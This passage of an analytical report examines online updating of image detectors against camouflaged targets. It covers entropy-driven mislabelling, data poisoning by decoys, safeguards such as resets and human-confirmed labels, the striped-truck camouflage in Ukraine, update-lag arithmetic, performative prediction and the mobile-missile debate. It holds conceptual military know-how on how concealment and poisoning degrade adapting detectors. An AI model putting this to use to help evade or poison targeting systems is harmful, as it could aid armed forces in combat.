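Their remedy is never to update the teacher. They tested this with four methods on five long classification tests, using two batch sizes. The original methods fell at least 1% below the unchanged model in 21 of the 40 combinations, compared with three when the teacher was fixed. On one long test, fixing the teacher raised AdaContrast's accuracy from 18.8% to 40.4% but lowered CoTTA's from 52.8% to 35.4%, because a fixed teacher also limits how far the student can adapt.

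Mixed conditions remain difficult. *TestMate* (2026) used a shuffled mixture of three image collections to test models that label every pixel, and CoTTA, Tent and EATA all did worse than not updating the model. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) observes that most studies examine changes in appearance, such as weather, and that the methods can struggle when classes become more or less common. At a wildlife camera, class frequencies change this way every season.

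### How a hidden target becomes background

Online updating can make a concealed target harder to find. Suppose a detector looks at a half-covered vehicle and assigns the region a probability of 0.40 for vehicle and 0.60 for background, which gives an entropy of 0.67. Lowering the vehicle probability to 0.30 reduces the entropy to 0.61, while raising it to 0.50 increases the entropy to 0.69. Entropy minimisation therefore pushes the region towards background.

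A teacher model can produce the same result. If it gives a vehicle under netting a score of 0.25 and the threshold for a pseudo-label is 0.3, the vehicle gets no label and the student learns to treat the netting as background. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's, and the next vehicle under similar netting may score lower. A single image has almost no effect, but a video of one such vehicle can repeat the error over hundreds of nearly identical frames. Ordinary retraining on unflagged images carries the same risk, but an audit can catch the error before the new version enters service.

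Yoo and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't train on pseudo-labels. But it ignores any region the detector considers more likely to be background than an object, so it learns nothing about a well-hidden target either. Its updates may still help indirectly by correcting for the fog or darkness that makes the target even harder to see.

Poisoning means feeding a system misleading data so that its updates make it worse. To poison ordinary retraining, an opponent has to get bad images past the people who label them. An online system has no such check, so anyone who can influence what the camera sees can influence the training. Decoys cause false alerts in a fixed detector only while they are in view, but an updating detector may treat its confident detections of them as correct labels, and the damage can remain after the decoys are gone.

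An opponent would usually have trouble doing this precisely, because they cannot see the model's parameters change and ordinary images dilute the misleading ones. The detector tests in the Yoo, Belal, VCR and Abedi papers do not establish how large the danger is, because they covered weather, poor light, artificial damage and changes of style or camera, with no opponent trying to hide targets or mislead the updates. For the same reason, their gains are not evidence that online updating helps against concealment.

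### Safeguards

Small changes limit the damage any one update can do. Adapters leave the original detector intact, so a team can remove them immediately. Step size matters too. When Sójka and colleagues made CoTTA's steps ten times larger on a long test with ten classes, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 10.3%, about the same as guessing.

Resets limit how long the damage lasts, though an opponent can mislead the model again after each one. RDumb resets the model every 64,000 images, or about every 18 hours at one image per second. A drone team could more simply reset it before each flight. Where targets may hide, the team should reset on a schedule even if it also uses an automatic trigger, since a few disguised vehicles might not set off the trigger, just as they might not set off a drift monitor.

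To check whether updates have made the detector worse, the team can run the original, unchanged, beside the updated one and send a reviewer every target that only the original finds. If these targets become more frequent, the updated model is probably losing some of its earlier ability to detect them. This check roughly doubles the computing needed for detection and, as in a trial run, leaves out targets that both models miss.

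Human-confirmed labels can fill that gap. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection* lists limited human supervision among the existing ways to improve pseudo-labels. A mine-clearance team could have a person confirm each detection before it becomes a training label. It could also add labelled images of planted mines, including disguised ones, to each round of updates. It should keep images of other planted mines out of training, test each updated model on them, and switch updating off if the updated model finds fewer of these mines than the original. Nobody can approve every version of a model that changes by the minute, so the approver would have to approve these limits instead.

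With these safeguards, online updating is most useful for temporary changes in light, weather or image quality. New disguises still require retraining the model on labelled images.

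## What happens when targets respond to each update

If opponents adopt a new disguise after each update, how much updating helps depends on how soon they change, what the change costs them and whether they learn that the old disguise has stopped working. In 2026, both sides in the war in Ukraine publicly described such a contest involving painted trucks, but neither published results.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

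In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks in bold black-and-white paint appeared on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes at least two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels. At the time, Ukraine was using drones to attack supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of these drones, the American-made Hornet, reportedly lets an operator select a vehicle that software may have flagged. Russian bloggers described the paint as an attempt to confuse such drones.

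The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint on warships in the First World War, which made it hard for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading. That history is weak evidence that the trucks' paint works. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites an objection from the military outlet Defense Express that recognition software doesn't rely on those visual estimates.

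Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, gave RFE/RL a different reason why the paint could defeat a fixed model. He said the painted trucks no longer look like the images the software trained on, although a person can easily see through the disguise. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the model on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern. Updates to the AI-image classifier RINE suggest that a useful first correction may need fewer images.

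Other specialists doubt that the paint helps much even at first. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report reposted by Modern Ghana, quotes Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, and Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI. Marijan said the paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on thermal imaging, because the engine would look as hot as before. Reynolds was more cautious, since the paint might itself reduce the heat signature or be combined with thermal camouflage.

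Human operators are another reason for doubt. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. Stripes make a truck easier for that person to notice. However, an operator who sees only the software's alerts may never look at a truck the software missed. Newdick also thinks the paint is probably meant to work during the search for targets, before an operator has picked one.

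Fast retraining could shorten any remaining benefit of the stripes. Newdick points out that developers can train on computer-generated scenes as well as real footage. They therefore don't need to wait for thousands of photographs. They could also teach a detector to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield has them. But Marijan warned that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

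The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine is "continuously adapting too", but he declined to give specifics. In July, The Economist reported a Brave1 spokesman's claim that Ukraine was adapting faster, according to a Spanish version of the article in Infobae. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Major Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said the paint would not hinder strikes at all. These claims all come from one side in the war, and none includes figures.

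No one has published a measurement of the paint's effect. An evaluator would need to know what share of striped trucks and what share of plain trucks the same software detected in similar conditions. Strike counts can't replace that comparison. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a Telegraph article, reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but the first photographs of painted trucks appeared only at the end of that month. The two patterns also don't show that Russia was responding to a software update, since both had appeared by June 1.

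### How update lag affects average recall

A simple model shows when adapting quickly is worthwhile. Suppose opponents introduce a new disguise every T days, and the team puts a corrected detector into service L days after each disguise first appears. This update lag, L, includes the time needed to notice the disguise. The detector faces an unfamiliar disguise for a share L/T of the time, or all of the time if L is at least as long as T.

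If recall is 85% on known disguises and 35% on new ones, average recall in percent is

85 − 50 × min(L/T, 1)

If targets adopt a new disguise every 30 days and the team takes 6 days to update the detector, the detector is out of date a fifth of the time and its average recall is 75%. If each update takes 180 days, the team never catches up and recall stays at 35%. Reported update times were close to 180 days before Project AMMO and close to 6 days after it.

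| New disguise every | 6-day lag | 30-day lag | 180-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| 30 days | 75% | 35% | 35% |
| 90 days | 82% | 68% | 35% |
| 365 days | 84% | 81% | 60% |

When targets change their disguise every 30 days, cutting the update lag from 180 days to 30 does not improve recall, because each update arrives just as targets abandon the disguise it corrects for. Each day cut below 30 adds about 1.7 points of recall.

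The team may save more days by noticing disguises sooner than by retraining faster. Suppose it needs 24 days to notice a disguise and 6 to retrain the detector. Halving the retraining time would save 3 days and raise recall from 35% to 40%, while halving the time to notice would save 12 days and raise recall to 55%.

A slow team may gain more than a fast one from a detector that is better at finding targets in new disguises. If more varied training raised recall on new disguises from 35% to 50%, average recall would rise by 15 points with a 180-day lag but by only 3 points with a 6-day lag.

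The model treats T as fixed, but opponents may keep a disguise until they see it fail. If they then need 24 days to replace it, the cycle lasts L + 24 days. Compared with the fixed-T model, average recall stays at 75% with a 6-day lag but rises to 41% with a 180-day lag, because opponents have little reason to change a disguise that works.

The model also assumes that every target changes at once. Repainting a fleet takes time, and if only half the trucks carry the new pattern, recall during the exposed days is 60% instead of 35%. Opponents can also use several disguises together or return to an old one that the detector no longer recognizes. Recall on new disguises may rise as the detector is trained on more patterns, or fall if opponents capture a copy of the detector and test their paint against it.

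Average recall also leaves out false alarms, and each pattern added to the training set may cause more of them. It gives every day equal weight, but opponents who know that a correction takes six days can move their most valuable vehicles during that time, when recall is 35%.

### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the general theory of models that change the data they are applied to. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced it in *Performative Prediction* (2020), with examples such as a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. The theory also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a model, which is closer to hiding from a detector.

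Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that follows once the model is in service. For a detector, D(θ) includes the disguises that opponents adopt in response to it. The model's average loss on these data is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_(z ~ D(θ)) [ℓ(z; θ)]

Here z is an example and ℓ is the loss. Repeated retraining chooses each new model to minimise the loss on data that the previous one produced:

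θ_(t+1) = arg min_θ E_(z ~ D(θ_t)) [ℓ(z; θ)]

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model: if the parameters change by a distance d, the data distribution shifts by at most εd. β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or data change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. It must be above zero, a property called strong convexity, so that the loss has a single lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

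The simplest case is a model consisting of one number, x, which predicts a quantity y with loss (y − x)². Suppose that deploying x makes y equal to 1 + εx. Retraining then replaces x with the observed value, 1 + εx. For this loss β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1.

Starting from 0 with ε = 0.5, retraining produces the successive models 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. They settle at 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With ε = 1.2, the models are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they grow without limit. The value −5 is still stable, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

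Another of their examples is closer to opponents who always choose the disguise the detector is not set for. The data are all 1 if x is below one half and all 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest data makes x alternate between 0 and 1, so the model is completely wrong every time, with a loss of 1. Leaving x at one half would give a loss of only 0.25.

Retraining on all the data collected so far does much better here. Starting from 0, the successive models are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4, approaching one half. This is a reason to keep images of old disguises in the training set even after opponents stop using them.

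Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a much more general result about "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss comes to match or beat that of the best single model in hindsight on the data that arrived. If the team picks at random among the successive models from such a method, the mixture becomes stable however the data change in response to the models. Stable means that no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data that the mixture produced.

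### Why the guarantees do not cover image detectors

A deep network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the first proof doesn't apply to an ordinary image detector. Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even if the data respond very weakly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes later results for non-convex losses, which guarantee only an approximately stable model. Farina and Perdomo's mixture requires a no-regret method, and the rates they give are for convex losses.

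Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by setting conditions on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the predictions. They prove that retraining then reaches a stable classifier or a small neighbourhood of one, provided the data respond weakly enough. They measure the response by

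χ² = ∫ (p_new − p_old)² / p_old

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of each kind of example before and after a change of model. If a disguise never occurred in the old data, p_old is zero for it and χ² is infinite. The proof can therefore cover opponents who use familiar disguises more or less often, but not opponents who invent one.

Opponents also violate the original framework's assumption that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. A crew that has learned which paint works will respond differently the second time. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, but the limits for deep networks still apply.

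Retraining can settle on the worst model available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In a version of their example where the model is a single number x, the data value is z = 0.75x and the loss is x²/2 − xz, which can be negative. Each round of retraining multiplies x by 0.75, so x goes from 4 to 3 to 2.25 and on toward 0. The performative risk is −0.25x², so it rises from −4 to −2.25 to −1.27 and on toward 0, its highest possible value. Every round makes the model worse, even though ε < γ/β holds throughout.

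A detector could similarly reach a point where retraining no longer improves it. If opponents respond to it by covering every vehicle so completely that no model could recognise one in the images, the detector will be stable but find almost nothing.

Miller and colleagues recommend estimating how a model will change the data it later encounters, and taking that change into account when choosing a model. A detector team could ask outsiders to design disguises against a candidate detector, then add examples to the training set before release. This makes the detector less vulnerable only if those disguises resemble what opponents do next.

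### What each side pays

Marijan called the truck paint a quick, low-cost tool, and painting one truck is certainly cheaper than retraining a detector. But opponents must pay to repaint every truck, while the team can copy one update to all its drones. If an update costs 20,000, as in the earlier retraining example, and repainting a truck costs 100 including labour, the two sides spend the same at 200 trucks. With 2,000 trucks, each change of pattern costs the opponents ten times as much as the team's update.

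This balance could shift back towards the hiders because they can paint only the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, while the team has to test each update and deal with any extra false alarms. Newdick reports that Schuyler Moore, the former US Central Command technology chief who spoke about the tyres on Russian bombers, suggested that programmers could spend inordinate amounts of time on one pattern and gain little once the next arrived.

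Whether decoys favor the attacker or the defender depends on how much the defender spends to intercept each one. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026, in *War on the Rocks*) reports that Russian decoy drones cost less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A $500,000 interceptor costs 50 times as much as a $10,000 decoy. Ukraine has since developed the Sting interceptor drone, which costs $2,500, a quarter of the price of that decoy.

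Those decoys imitate a radar reflection, so the prices are only indirect evidence about image detectors. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, proposes that they affect automated classifiers but does not report having observed this.

The same reasoning applies to a fake truck. Published prices for a Hornet drone range from about $4,600 to $6,000. If each fake attracts one drone, the attacker loses more money than the defender only if the fake costs less than the drone. If a reviewer rejects the fake in five seconds, the attacker loses almost nothing.

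### The dispute over mobile missile launchers

Most nuclear powers put missiles on vehicles so that an enemy can't destroy them all in a first attack. Specialists disagree about whether better detection is now removing that protection or cheaper deception is preserving it.

Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, argues that detection is gaining on concealment. He expects the gain to come from AI directing and combining drone video, satellite images, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers, rather than from a breakthrough in any one sensor. If five sources each had an independent 30% chance of locating a launcher, at least one would locate it 83% of the time. Paint that fools a camera would not hide a tracked phone. The sources are not truly independent, though, since a launcher in a tunnel may escape several at once.

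Fetter and Sankaran (2024) write in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies could make it possible to track launchers persistently, but could also offer new ways to deceive an adversary. On the tracking side, the commercial operator Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that can photograph a given place six times a day on average, and it plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day.

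The average gap between pictures would then fall from four hours to 48 minutes. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour could travel 160 kilometres in the longer gap and 32 in the shorter one. If we ignore roads and terrain, the area to search would shrink from about 80,000 square kilometres to 3,200. False alarms could still overwhelm the searcher. Project Maven reportedly made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine, and at that rate the smaller area would produce 32,000. Maven's rate comes from different images and targets, so this is only a rough indication.

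Much of the disagreement is about how many launchers the searcher must find. If the owner has 20 and the searcher has an independent 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all 20 is only 12%. With a 99% chance for each, it rises to 82%. The owner may need only one or two launchers to survive. The owner can also save a new disguise for a crisis, which might end before anyone could retrain a detector. In that case, only recall on unfamiliar disguises would matter.

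Hiding also carries a serious risk, because dispersing missiles could provoke the attack they were meant to survive. Bracken points out that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and launchers that stay at known bases are easy to find.

Detection is probably gaining on deception in routine tracking, but when an attack must find every launcher, the side hiding them still has the easier task. This judgement rests more on arithmetic than on tests, because governments keep these programmes highly secret. Bracken expects the fear of being tracked to drive an arms race even if no attack ever comes. In 2019, US intelligence forecast that China would double its strategic nuclear forces within a decade, and Bracken suggests that Beijing may already have concluded that its launchers were becoming easier to find.
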